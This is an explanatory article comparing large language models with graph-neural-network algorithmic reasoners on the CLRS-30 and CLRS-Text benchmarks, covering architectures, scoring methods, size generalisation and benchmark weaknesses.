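# Testing whether large language models can reason about algorithms, and how they compare with neural algorithmic reasoners

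## What it means to test a model on an algorithm

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that turns any valid input into the right output. Examples include insertion sort, which puts a list of numbers in order, and Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. Such algorithms are convenient for testing neural networks because computer scientists have proved that they work and can run them on as many inputs as they like with little computation. A researcher generates a new input, runs the algorithm to get the right answer, and compares the network's answer with it.

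Researchers test two kinds of network this way. A large language model (LLM) is a transformer, the network design used in systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits). A neural algorithmic reasoner (NAR) is a much smaller network trained only to imitate algorithms. Tests of the two often use the same algorithms, but whether their scores can be compared fairly depends on what each test requires and how it counts errors.

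### One sort, written two ways

The list [5 2 4 3 1] is one *instance* of the sorting problem, meaning one concrete input, and its *problem size*, n, is 5. Insertion sort works through the list from left to right, inserting each number into its place among those already sorted. It puts the 2 in front of the 5, the 4 between the 2 and the 5, the 3 between the 2 and the 4, and the 1 at the front. The sequence of states the list passes through is the *trace*. Papers on neural algorithmic reasoners call these intermediate states "hints".

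Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, use this very list to show how a sort becomes a graph. Their test set, CLRS-30, covers 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. Each number becomes a node that carries the number's value and its original position. The network never moves the numbers about. For every node it predicts a pointer to the node that comes before it in the list, and the head of the list points to itself. Sorting then means redirecting pointers:

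| Just inserted | List | 5 points to | 2 points to | 4 points to | 3 points to | 1 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 5 2 4 3 1 | itself | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 5 4 3 1 | 2 | itself | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 4 5 3 1 | 4 | itself | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 3 4 5 1 | 4 | itself | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | itself |

Two markers, i and j, also move across the nodes. Marker j shows how far the scan has come, and i shows the slot where the current element belongs. The textbook's version moves i back one place at a time. CLRS-30 leaves those moves out of the trace because a graph network can compare an element with all the others at once.

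*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) turns the same run into a line of text. The prompt gives the algorithm's name and the unsorted list. The model has to continue with [2 5 4 3 1], then [2 4 5 3 1], then [2 3 4 5 1], then a vertical bar and the answer, [1 2 3 4 5]. To keep traces short enough for small models, the default format omits the markers i and j and prints only the variable that ends up as the answer. So even with the same algorithm and list, the two kinds of network learn from different amounts of information about the intermediate steps.

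Sorting algorithms all give the same answer, so only the trace distinguishes them. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, has [2 4 3 1 5] after its first sweep, a list that insertion sort never produces from the same input.

### How the two kinds of network compute

An LLM produces its output one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again with the longer text. Any intermediate work it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. A *reasoning model* is an LLM trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

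Most NARs are graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN keeps a state, a vector of numbers, for each node, and updates all the states together by passing messages between nodes. Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, give a compact form of the update:

$$m_u = \max_{v = 1, \dots, N} \psi(h_u, h_v), \qquad h_u^{\text{new}} = \phi(h_u, m_u)$$

Here u is the node being updated, $h_u$ is its state before the step, and $h_u^{\text{new}}$ is its state afterwards. The index v runs over all N nodes of the graph. The function ψ takes the current states of u and v and computes the message from v to u. Taking the maximum of each component across the N message vectors gives a single vector, $m_u$. The function φ then combines $m_u$ with $h_u$ to produce $h_u^{\text{new}}$. Both ψ and φ are small neural networks, and training adjusts their weights.

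Inserting the 3 shows why taking a maximum is useful. The list is [2 4 5 3 1], and the 3 belongs directly after the largest number in the sorted part that is smaller than 3. Suppose ψ outputs the sender's value if the sender is in the sorted part and is below 3, and a very low number otherwise. The maximum over all messages is then 2, which is the number the 3 must point to. The architecture can represent this solution, though training may not produce it.

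The network applies the same ψ and φ at every step, just as an algorithm repeats the body of a loop. Neither depends on N, so a network trained on 16 nodes can run on 64 unchanged. An encoder turns the values, positions and markers into starting states, and a decoder turns states into predictions. Training penalises wrong final pointers and usually also wrong hints at each step. At test time the network makes a complete *rollout*, in which each step starts from the network's previous result, including any errors.

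### Carrying out, solving, programming

A model could "do" insertion sort in three senses. It could work through the algorithm itself, state by state. It could return a sorted list by any method, or it could write a sorting program for a computer to run. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of ability at the others.

A network trained on insertion sort's trace can sort correctly without using insertion sort. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard CLRS-30 network on lists of 16 numbers and then applied its output decoder partway through the run. After four steps, the decoder already produced fully sorted lists for half of 64 test lists, although insertion sort itself never finished before step 14. The network's hint predictions stayed poor throughout. The decoder was not designed for use mid-run, so the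 experiment does not identify the method the network had found, but it is good evidence that the method was not insertion sort.

Giving a model the instructions also does not guarantee that it will execute them. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 LLMs complete arithmetic procedures in which each step combined two earlier results, so the models had nothing to discover or choose. Their average accuracy still fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures.

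*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares solving problems in words with writing programs to solve them, using 40 algorithmic tasks, some of them from CLRS-30. Six LLMs reasoning in words got 17.2% of answers right. When the same models wrote a Python program and then traced its execution themselves, they got 17.4%. When a computer ran the programs, 48.8% of the answers were right. In 33.1% of cases, running the program gave the right answer but the model's own trace did not; the reverse happened in 1.6%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term *knowing-doing gap* for this pattern, in which an LLM produces the correct algorithm, even as working code, but cannot execute it. The six models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all small or fast versions, so the percentages are a poor guide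 to the best current systems.

A working program is also weaker evidence of reasoning when the algorithm is well known, because public repositories contain code for textbook algorithms and the model may be reproducing it. CLRS-Text therefore disallows *tool use*, meaning that the model cannot run code or call another program while it answers.

### Why researchers test on larger instances

A test is *in-distribution* when its instances come from the same source as the training data, with the same sizes and spread of values. It is *out-of-distribution* when they come from a different source, which in this field mostly means larger instances. CLRS-30 trains networks on 16-node instances, checks them on new instances of the same size, then tests them on 64-node instances.

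Insertion sort's instructions are the same for a list of any length, so a network that has learned them should sort 64 numbers as reliably as 16, whereas one that depends on some regularity of short lists might not. Veličković and colleagues therefore treat *size generalisation*, staying correct on instances larger than any in training, as a sign of how far a model has learned the algorithm itself. Networks sometimes achieve this in full. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built one that reduces each node to one of six discrete roles after every step. It trained only on lists of length 16 and then sorted every test list of length 64 and 128. But they gave the network the outcome of each comparison, and without an extra training signal for the end of the inner loop, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16.

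Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, state the requirement formally. A model M that has learned task T from a training distribution alone generalises if

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{test}}}\left[M(x) = T(x)\right] > 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $D_{\text{test}}$ is the test distribution and ε a small error rate. The test may combine elements and operations in new ways, but each must have occurred in training. They point out that "length" covers different things even in arithmetic: adding longer numbers is one kind of stretch, and adding more numbers is another.

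An experiment in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* supports that warning. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained 23 copies of a GNN on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node one hop at a time. Six copies reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on graphs that were both deep and dense, where they marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. Adding more nodes alone would not have tested such long searches, because the random graphs in the benchmark they used average only about four hops in depth even at 800 nodes.

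LLMs are harder to test because hardly anyone outside the developer knows what the training data contained. One way around this is to fine-tune a model on chosen sizes and test it on others, as *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* does. Another is to keep the rule fixed and increase the problem size. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the order of the two people at the ends of the line. They asked each question in two equivalent wordings. GPT-4.1 answered both correctly in 97.0% of pairs with four people and 56.8% with 1,024. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort was almost perfect up to 1,024 people, but at 2,048 it got 94.0% on the original wording and only 65.0% on the equivalent one. The statements in the 2,048-person test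 also differed in form, so length may not be the only cause. Jiang and Zhai stress that a finite test can expose a failure but can never prove that a model won't fail at larger sizes.

### Reasoning as a robust procedure

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* defines reasoning as "a robust procedure for solving instances of a problem". The procedure need not be perfectly accurate, since human reasoning is not, and the model need not write it out, but the model must behave consistently across diverse instances. This definition leads naturally to testing models on textbook algorithms, which are robust procedures by construction, and to testing them out of distribution.

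Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, object to the usual reading of failure on such tests. Suppose a model knows the procedure and gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes t steps without error with probability $p^t$, and its chance falls to one half at about

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. For p = 0.99 that is 69 steps; for p = 0.999 it is 693. A model with the right procedure and a small slip rate will therefore collapse on large instances, and the collapse alone does not show an inability to reason. To isolate execution, they handed models a table of words and numbers and told them which numbers to add to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate steps, was nearly perfect on the first addition and below 50% within 15 turns. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on managed more than 2,100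 steps in one go. The independence assumption turned out to be too kind to models that answer directly, because their earlier mistakes, once in the text, made further mistakes more likely.

The objection holds against anyone who takes a falling accuracy curve as proof that the model lacks the procedure. It is a weaker objection to the definition, under which a model that can sort ten numbers but not a hundred lacks robustness, whatever the cause. A researcher has to examine the trace to find the cause. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also calls for evaluating the intermediate steps, but it defines reasoning more strictly, as using the results so far to choose each next step and decide when to stop. The original CLRS-30 evaluation would not meet that definition because it tells the network how many steps to run.

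### Counting errors

Papers score outputs in two main ways. The *element score* is the share of the output's elements that are correct; GNN papers call it node accuracy, micro-F1 or the CLRS score. *Exact match* counts an answer only if every element is correct, and appears in GNN papers as graph accuracy. If a model gets each element right with probability a, and errors are independent, its exact-match rate on n elements is $a^n$. A network with 96% of elements correct on outputs of 64 elements would thus get

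$$0.96^{64} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7% of whole answers right.

Real results can be close to what independent errors would predict. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) reports 98% node accuracy and 21% graph accuracy for a GNN running Bellman-Ford, a shortest-path algorithm, on 64-node graphs; independence would predict 27%. In the experiments of *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), the same estimate came within three percentage points of the true figure. But the estimate can be far off when errors are not independent. A model with 96% element accuracy could get 96% of outputs exactly right if all its errors fell in a few entirely wrong outputs, or none if every output contained two or three errors.

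The answer format also affects the score. Suppose a model stops one insertion short and returns [2 3 4 5 1] instead of [1 2 3 4 5]. If the answer is scored as text, position by position, every element is wrong and the element score is 0%. If it is scored as pointers from each element to its predecessor, the 3, 4 and 5 are correct and the score is 60%. Exact match is zero in both formats, so it is the safer measure for comparing across them, but it hides how close an answer came. For that reason, Bounsi and colleagues chose the element score for language models, with an automatic zero for outputs of the wrong length.

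The element score can be badly wrong when a problem has several correct answers. If [0 1] and [1 0] are both valid, a scorer that accepts either value in each place gives full marks to [1 1], which is invalid. CLRS-30 avoids this by fixing a tie-break, so that only one answer counts as correct. However, a network can then lose marks for a valid depth-first traversal of a graph because it visited the nodes in a different order.

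## How graph neural networks perform on CLRS-30

CLRS-30 is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* contains all thirty of its algorithms. In 2022 the best network got about half of the output elements right on its 64-node instances, and by November 2026 the best got about 97%. Some of that rise came from better architectures and some from training on more data. The test graphs are also large but shallow, so a high score is weaker evidence of size generalisation than it seems.

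### How the benchmark is built

Veličković and colleagues began with 94 algorithms and data structures from the textbook and removed those they could not test cleanly. They dropped NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast exact algorithm, because they needed correct answers for large inputs. They dropped tasks whose answer is a number, such as maximum flow, because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. Shortest-path algorithms survived because a network can answer with pointers, one from each node to the node before it on the route, while the distances appear only in the trace. Standalone data structures went too, and so did algorithms such as merge sort that need memory beyond the objects in the input. That left eight families:

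| Family | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Sorting | insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort |
| Searching | minimum, binary search, quickselect |
| Divide and conquer | maximum subarray |
| Greedy | activity selection, task scheduling |
| Dynamic programming | matrix chain order, longest common subsequence, optimal binary search tree |
| Graphs | breadth-first and depth-first search, topological sort, articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components, Kruskal, Prim, Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra, shortest paths in acyclic graphs, Floyd-Warshall |
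| Strings | naive matching, Knuth-Morris-Pratt matching |
| Geometry | segment intersection, Graham scan, Jarvis march |

CLRS-30 labels every variable in an algorithm by its role (input, output or part of the trace), its location (a node, a pair of nodes or the whole graph) and its type (such as a number, a yes-or-no mark or a pointer). *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) uses breadth-first search as an example. Each node's input is its index and a mark showing whether the search starts there, and the network also receives the graph's edges. After the last step, the decoder computes a score for every pair of nodes i and j, and node i points to the j with the highest score. The index is a number between 0 and 1 and is also used to break ties, with the smaller index going first.

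Veličković and colleagues shortened the other traces as they had shortened insertion sort's, and tried to make each state predictable from the previous one with a single round of messages.

For each algorithm, the original data set has 1,000 training and 32 validation instances of 16 nodes, and 32 test instances of 64 nodes. Algorithms that return one answer for the whole graph get 64 times as many. Most graphs are Erdős–Rényi random graphs, in which each possible edge is present with a fixed probability, and numerical inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The benchmark's software can generate unlimited new training instances. The score is the element score, not exact match.

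### From 50% to 88%

The original paper compares five *processors*, the part of a network between the encoder and decoder that carries out the repeated step. On new 16-node instances, a message-passing network that connects every node to every other scored above 90% on nearly all the algorithms, but on 64-node instances it averaged 44.99%. The Pointer Graph Network, which passes messages only along edges in the input or pointers in the trace, had the highest 64-node average, 50.84%, although it scored only 15% on sorting and 2% on strings. Both 64-node averages are means of the eight family averages, so maximum subarray, the only algorithm in its family, counts as much as all twelve graph algorithms together. Later papers average over the thirty algorithms instead, and Mahdavi and colleagues report 52.31% for the Pointer Graph Network on that basis.

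Later in 2022, Ibarz and colleagues introduced Triplet-GMPNN, which computes messages for triples of nodes as well as pairs. It averages 80.04% in the comparison in *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026). Ibarz and colleagues also trained one such processor on all thirty algorithms together.

An algorithm's current state determines its next state, so a network does not need to remember earlier steps, and doing so may only accumulate errors. Bohde and colleagues built G-ForgetNet (2024) on this observation. At each step, it discards the old state and rebuilds it from the input and the network's own prediction of the trace, as Mohsenvand (2026) explains in *Attention at Absolute Zero*. G-ForgetNet averages 82.89%. It improved on Triplet-GMPNN for most algorithms, but it scored 74.31% on depth-first search, where Triplet-GMPNN had a perfect score.

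Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning restricts the state instead of discarding it. Each state must take one of a fixed set of values, and attention must select one node instead of blending several, much as in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's six-role sorting network. This leaves so few possibilities that researchers can check every transition to show that a trained network is correct on graphs of any size. But the method relies heavily on traces. During training, the network receives the true state at every step and runs for the true number of steps. Mohsenvand reports that without traces, its breadth-first search labels only 79% of nodes correctly on 64-node graphs.

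The encoder was losing information as well. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, added a second decoder that has to recover the current state directly from the encoder's output, before the processor has touched it. The training loss at each step becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

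where the first term penalises errors in the next state, the second penalises errors in recovering the current one, and λ sets the balance. Together with a more elaborate encoder, this raised the average from 83.63% to 87.11%. Hiding parts of the state during training, so that the encoder had to exploit the correlations between variables, raised it to 88.41%.

### FloydNet: a state for every pair of nodes

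All the networks so far keep their main state on individual nodes. Many algorithms keep theirs on pairs. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest route between every two nodes, keeps a table of distances D and improves it by trying each node j as a stop on the way from i to k:

$$D_{ik} \leftarrow \min(D_{ik},\; D_{ij} + D_{jk})$$

If the best known route from i to k has length 9, but the routes from i to j and from j to k have lengths 3 and 4, the entry for i and k in the table of route lengths drops to 7. A network that keeps states only on nodes has to compress this whole table into one vector per node.

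Yu and colleagues give every ordered pair (i, k) its own vector, $R_{ik}$, and update it through every third node j, which they call a pivot. Their *pivotal attention* first computes three vectors, using learned matrices W:

$$q_{ik} = W_Q R_{ik}$$

$$\kappa_{ijk} = W_{K,L} R_{ij} + W_{K,R} R_{jk}, \qquad \nu_{ijk} = W_{V,L} R_{ij} + W_{V,R} R_{jk}$$

The query q depends on the pair that the layer is updating. The key κ and the value ν depend on the two legs of the detour through j. The layer compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

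$$\alpha_{ijk} = \frac{\exp(q_{ik} \cdot \kappa_{ijk} / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_p \exp(q_{ik} \cdot \kappa_{ipk} / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_{ik} = \sum_j \alpha_{ijk}\, \nu_{ijk}$$

Here d is the length of the query vector and p runs over all pivots. The layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel, each with different matrices, and combines their outputs. It then adds the result to $R_{ik}$ and passes the sum through a small network.

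Like Floyd-Warshall, FloydNet updates each pair of nodes by combining the two legs of a route through a pivot node. Floyd-Warshall tries the pivots in order and always adds the legs and takes a minimum, whereas FloydNet tries all the pivots at once and learns how to combine the legs and which pivots matter. Each layer can join two routes that the previous layer assembled, so after L layers a route can span up to $2^L$ of the original pairs.

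FloydNet averages 96.64% on the 64-node test when trained on unlimited fresh instances, and 90.13% when trained on the benchmark's fixed training set. Some algorithms gain much more from the fresh instances, such as Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matching, which rises from 27% to 99%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the network fitting the small training set too early. Even with the fixed set, FloydNet beats every earlier network in their comparison by a wide margin, so the pair states clearly help.

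### The zero-temperature pair layer

Mohsenvand keeps FloydNet's pair states and third nodes but replaces the weighted average, on the grounds that it blurs as the input grows. Softmax, the function that produces FloydNet's weights, gives a candidate with score s a weight proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where T is the *temperature*. Suppose the right candidate beats n equally bad ones by a margin Δ. Its weight is then

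$$\frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

With Δ/T = 4, the right candidate gets 78% of the weight against 15 other candidates, 46% against 63, and 5% against 1,000. A network that learned a large enough margin for 16 nodes can therefore fail on 64, even if what it learned is correct.

Lowering the temperature towards zero removes this dilution. In the limit, the only things that still matter are the best score and the number of candidates that share it, and Mohsenvand's layer computes these directly. For each pair (i, j), it applies one learned yes-or-no test A to the leg from i to k and another, B, to the leg from k to j, and counts the third nodes that pass both:

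$$N(i,j) = \sum_k A(i,k)\,B(k,j)$$

The layer compares the counts in pairs and passes on only whether the first is larger than the second and whether they are equal. For example, one count might be the number of two-edge routes from node i to node j, and the other the number from j to i. If there are two routes from i to j and one back, the layer outputs "larger" and "not equal". These bits stay exact however many nodes the graph has.

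Setting the temperature to zero leaves two problems. Small errors in learned scores are harmless among 16 items but can change which item is selected among thousands, so the layer compares the input's numbers directly instead of their learned scores. A network that carries real numbers from one loop (one application of the layer) to the next also gradually drifts, so the layer rebuilds its state in each loop from the input and the bits. Mohsenvand calls a network with zero temperature and both of these features a *cold* block. In a separate task, picking the highest-priority item from a set, such a network trained on sets of at most 16 items was right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384. The published softmax network was right on 22.6% of sets of 4,096.

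The *general* block, a compromise, has the best CLRS-30 average of any single design. Half of its channels count in the way just described, and the other half record the strength of the best third node as a real number. The block also carries a real-valued state from loop to loop. Mohsenvand trained it without traces on instances of 4 to 16 items. Separate networks for each algorithm average 97.04%. A single network for all thirty algorithms averages 97.20% over three training runs, which ranged from 97.01% to 97.34%.

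Two adjustments contributed to that shared network's score. Mohsenvand rescaled the deadlines in task scheduling, a step the benchmark does not prescribe, and ran depth-first search for as many loops as there are nodes. An earlier version without these changes averaged 96.87%. Mohsenvand also chose the final design after scoring several on the official test, which could have inflated the result, but the final network still averaged 97.06% on a newly generated 64-node test. The lead over FloydNet is real but small. The separately trained general blocks beat FloydNet's published scores on 10 algorithms, tie on 7 and lose on 13.

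Choosing settings for each algorithm separately raises the average to 97.98%. Mohsenvand uses the cold block or a close relative for most of the algorithms whose answers depend only on comparisons between numbers, such as sorting, and the general block for the rest. This figure deserves less weight because Mohsenvand changed some of the choices after seeing results. With the originally registered choices, the average is 94.77%. Most of the gap comes from quickselect, which finds the median of a list and scored 16.19% with its registered settings. Mohsenvand also reports averages of up to 98.48%, but those rely on non-standard inputs, built-in arithmetic or picking the best network for each algorithm afterwards.

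| Network | Average at 64 nodes | Trained with traces |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer Graph Network (2022) | 52.31% | yes |
| Triplet-GMPNN (2022) | 80.04% | yes |
| G-ForgetNet (2024) | 82.89% | yes |
| Reconstruction with masking (2026) | 88.41% | yes |
| FloydNet (2026), as published | 96.64% | on 10 of 30 algorithms |
| FloydNet (2026), no traces | 94.81% | no |
| General block (2026), one per algorithm | 97.04% | no |
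| General block (2026), one for all thirty | 97.20% | no |
| Settings chosen per algorithm (2026), as first registered | 94.77% | no |
| Settings chosen per algorithm (2026), after changes | 97.98% | no |

On 9 of the 12 algorithms that depend only on comparisons, the cold block got every test instance entirely right in every training run, an advantage that an average does not show. Replacing the input's numbers with others in the same relative order also cannot change its answers. Mohsenvand proved this, then checked more than five million answers and found none that changed. The same test on the general block changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers for Bellman-Ford.

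### Are traces worth training on?

Veličković and colleagues considered traces fundamental to progress. They argued that more than one algorithm may fit a small set of inputs and answers, so training a network on answers alone does not favor a method that works on larger inputs.

Mahdavi and colleagues made the first broad comparison of training with and without traces. They tested three of the original processors, and all three scored higher on average without traces. The fully connected message-passing network's average rose from 51.02% to 60.04%, and it did better on 22 of the 30 algorithms. They also objected to traces on practical grounds, because a new or NP-hard problem may have none to learn from.

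Yu and colleagues found more mixed results with FloydNet. Training on traces raised the score on depth-first search from 75% to 100% and helped on all three dynamic-programming algorithms, but it lowered the score on binary search from 94% to 25%. Predicting traces takes so much memory that the networks trained on them had 8 layers, while the others had 32 to 80, and on nine algorithms training with traces ran out of memory. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of traces, and having fewer layers may account for some of the harm.

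Mohsenvand's results further weaken the case for traces. The general block, trained only on answers, beats FloydNet's score with traces or comes within 0.2 points of it on all three dynamic-programming algorithms and on maximum subarray. It still lags far behind only on depth-first search, where it scores 73%, but a version that rebuilds its bits in each loop reaches 100%, also without traces. Traces are evidently no longer necessary for a high score, but they remain useful when the goal is to make the network follow a particular algorithm.

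### The algorithms that still fail

A few algorithms account for most of the remaining errors:

| Algorithm | FloydNet, as published | General block, one per algorithm | General block, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.87% | 82.71% | 82.44% |
| Maximum subarray | 86.20% | 87.86% | 87.55% |
| Strongly connected components | 90.07% | 90.61% | 88.00% |
| Depth-first search | 100.00% | 72.97% | 79.62% |
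| Task scheduling | 91.05% | 89.00% | 99.07% |
| Quickselect | 80.33% | 99.77% | 99.82% |

Mohsenvand traced several of these failures to a cause and tested a remedy. In depth-first search, the cause is drift. The search follows one path as far as it can before backing up, so each decision depends on many earlier ones. At depths that occurred in training, the right parent node outscored the alternatives by about 15. Deeper in the search, that margin fell to between 4.4 and −0.6, and the network picks the wrong parent when the margin is negative. The version that rebuilds its state avoids this drift, and when it compared positions instead of encoding them, it was right on every graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. Its loops must still grow with the graph, a limit that follows from complexity theory.

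Errors on strongly connected components, groups of nodes that can all reach one another, come from the training data. Most wrong answers have the right component but the wrong entry point, a node that an edge from another component leads into. Small random graphs rarely have components with several entry points. When Mohsenvand trained the cold variant on graphs designed to contain such components, its score rose from 90.02% to 98.21%. A person had to diagnose the problem first, so Mohsenvand also tried an automatic method. It altered small graphs one edge at a time and added those on which several trained networks gave different answers to the training set. This method alone raised the score to 97.12%.

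The optimal binary search tree problem is harder. Its textbook solution is a short recurrence that fills in a table of costs, but training does not find it. A search through 219,672 small programs found it from only 200 training inputs, and it was right on every official test answer. This shows that the training data contain enough information and that the shortfall lies in gradient descent, which trains these networks by making small adjustments to their weights. It does not show that a learner could discover the solution unaided, because Mohsenvand already knew the solution when writing the grammar of those programs. Maximum subarray seems to have the same problem. A block with the recurrence built in was exact, but one that had to learn the tests inside it reached only 46%.

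### What 64 nodes fail to test

CLRS-30's data have faults that affect how to read all these scores. Mahdavi and colleagues showed that an apparent failure to handle larger graphs can come from how the benchmark numbers the nodes. In a 16-node graph, the indices are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They took a network that performed depth-first search perfectly on graphs of that size and gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. The network failed, although the graph was no larger than those in training, because all the indices lay between 0 and 0.25. The benchmark's later software randomises these indices during training.

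They also complain that the graphs vary too little. Most have an edge probability of one half, so a node has on average 7.5 neighbours in a 16-node graph and 31.5 in a 64-node graph, and individual graphs differ little from these averages. Rare structures hardly appear, which can make a test too easy. One of their own networks scored 98.69% at finding bridges, the edges whose removal splits a graph, but nearly all the bridges in the test set belonged to simple chains attached to the main part of the graph, so a network could score well by spotting chains.

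Validation on 16-node graphs does little to help choose between networks. Several architectures found articulation points (nodes whose removal splits a graph) perfectly at that size, but scored from 69% to 88% on larger graphs. On the task of finding bridges, the score on larger graphs rose during training from about 30% to over 90% after the 16-node score had almost stopped improving.

More nodes do not necessarily make a search longer, as the breadth-first search experiments of Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also suggested. Mohsenvand measured the official Bellman-Ford test and found that the farthest node on each graph is only 4 to 7 edges from the source. A network that could follow routes only about that long would lose no accuracy on this test. To check for this, Mohsenvand ran trained Bellman-Ford networks on a map of 250 towns where the farthest lies 63 roads away. The general block,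 which scores 99.67% on the official test, predicted the previous town correctly for only 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns in its three training runs. The cold block was right for all 250 towns every time, but a fixed rule inside it adds up the route lengths, so it had not learned the arithmetic. Mohsenvand excludes results that use this rule from the 97.98% average.

Larger benchmarks address part of this. In 2023, Minder and colleagues released SALSA-CLRS, which uses sparse graphs (those with few edges per node) and much larger problem sizes. GraphBench, a broader suite of graph-learning tests, also includes algorithmic tasks and measures out-of-distribution performance. Yu and colleagues adapted the SALSA-CLRS approach, without following its exact protocol, to test FloydNet on 160-node random graphs after training on 16 nodes. Without traces, FloydNet scored 100% on breadth-first search,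 99.3% on Dijkstra and 97.6% on minimum spanning trees, but only 60.6% on depth-first search. With traces, its scores fell to 75.2% on Dijkstra, 38.9% on minimum spanning trees and 26.4% on depth-first search. FloydNet's perfect depth-first search score at 64 nodes came from a run with traces, so it is weak evidence of how the model performs on larger graphs.

### What the scores cost

These networks need much more computation than the algorithms they imitate. A pair layer considers every combination of a pair of nodes and a third node, so its work grows with the cube of the number of nodes, n. That means 4,096 combinations at 16 nodes, 262,144 at 64 and a billion at 1,000, repeated in every layer or loop. Breadth-first search looks at each edge only once or twice. Yu and colleagues wrote code that keeps memory use proportional to n² instead of n³, but the computation remains cubic, and they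 rule out graphs with millions of nodes.

The networks also differ greatly in size. A 32-layer FloydNet has 73 million weights, while Mohsenvand's general block has about 147,000 because it reuses the same weights in every loop. FloydNet and most of the others need a separate network for each algorithm. Mohsenvand's algorithms share the general block, but each still has its own input and output layers.

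These networks also require each problem to be represented as nodes, edges and typed variables. CLRS-30 provides its problems in this format, and its algorithms were chosen partly because they fit it. FloydNet cannot process a shortest-path question written in ordinary English on its own, which is one reason researchers, including Mohsenvand, have attached such networks to language models that read the text.

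## Language models trained to carry out algorithms step by step

A language model can read any written problem without needing nodes, pointers or typed variables, and it uses the same input and output layers for every algorithm. To be certain that the test sizes are new to the model, researchers train it themselves on instances they generate.

### Turning CLRS-30 into text

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* converts the graph traces of CLRS-30 into strings. One example is Bellman-Ford on a graph of five nodes, numbered 0 to 4. The prompt gives the algorithm's name, the source node (0), a table of edge lengths and a starting list of pointers, [0 1 2 3 4], in which every node points to itself. The model has to continue with [0 0 0 3 4], in which nodes 1 and 2 point to the source because they are its direct neighbours. It then has to give the answer, [0 0 0 1 2], in which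 node 3 points to node 1 and node 4 points to node 2.

The trace contains only these pointers. Bellman-Ford also keeps each node's distance from the source and uses the distances to choose the pointers. For example, the route to node 3 has length 3 through node 1 and length 4 through node 2. Neither length appears in the text, so the model has to compute both without writing them down.

The benchmark's designers left such variables out by default to save space, though users can change this. A table with an entry for every pair of nodes has n² entries for n nodes, or 4,096 for 64 nodes. Printing it once would fill at least half of the 8,192 tokens that the small model in their experiment can read. With only one variable printed, some traces repeat themselves. For example, insertion sort on an already sorted list prints the same list at every step. The designers kept these repetitions because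 they indicate how much work the problem needs.

CLRS-Text generates its instances on demand, so each evaluation can use new ones. Models can do well on a fixed test set and then lose much of their accuracy when the numbers in the problems change, a drop known as the *reasoning gap*. New instances guard against this only if evaluators generate them. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, smcleish's *CLRS-Text-test* also provides five test sets as fixed files of about 100,000 examples each, which could end up in a later model's training data.

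### Gemma 2B on larger instances

The designers trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on all thirty algorithms together. They generated 10,000 prompts for each algorithm at each training size, about two million in all. For insertion sort, the sizes ran from 4 to 31 with gaps, so they could test the model on unseen sizes both within and above that range. Other algorithms had fewer training sizes, to avoid overfilling the model's context. Bubble sort had only 4, 5 and 10, and finding bridges had only 4 and 5.

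They also trained a version with randomised position codes. A transformer receives a code for each token's position in the text, and a text longer than any in training normally contains codes that did not occur in training. With randomised codes, the tokens in each training text are numbered in increasing order with numbers drawn at random from a wide range, here up to 10,000, so high numbers occur in training too.

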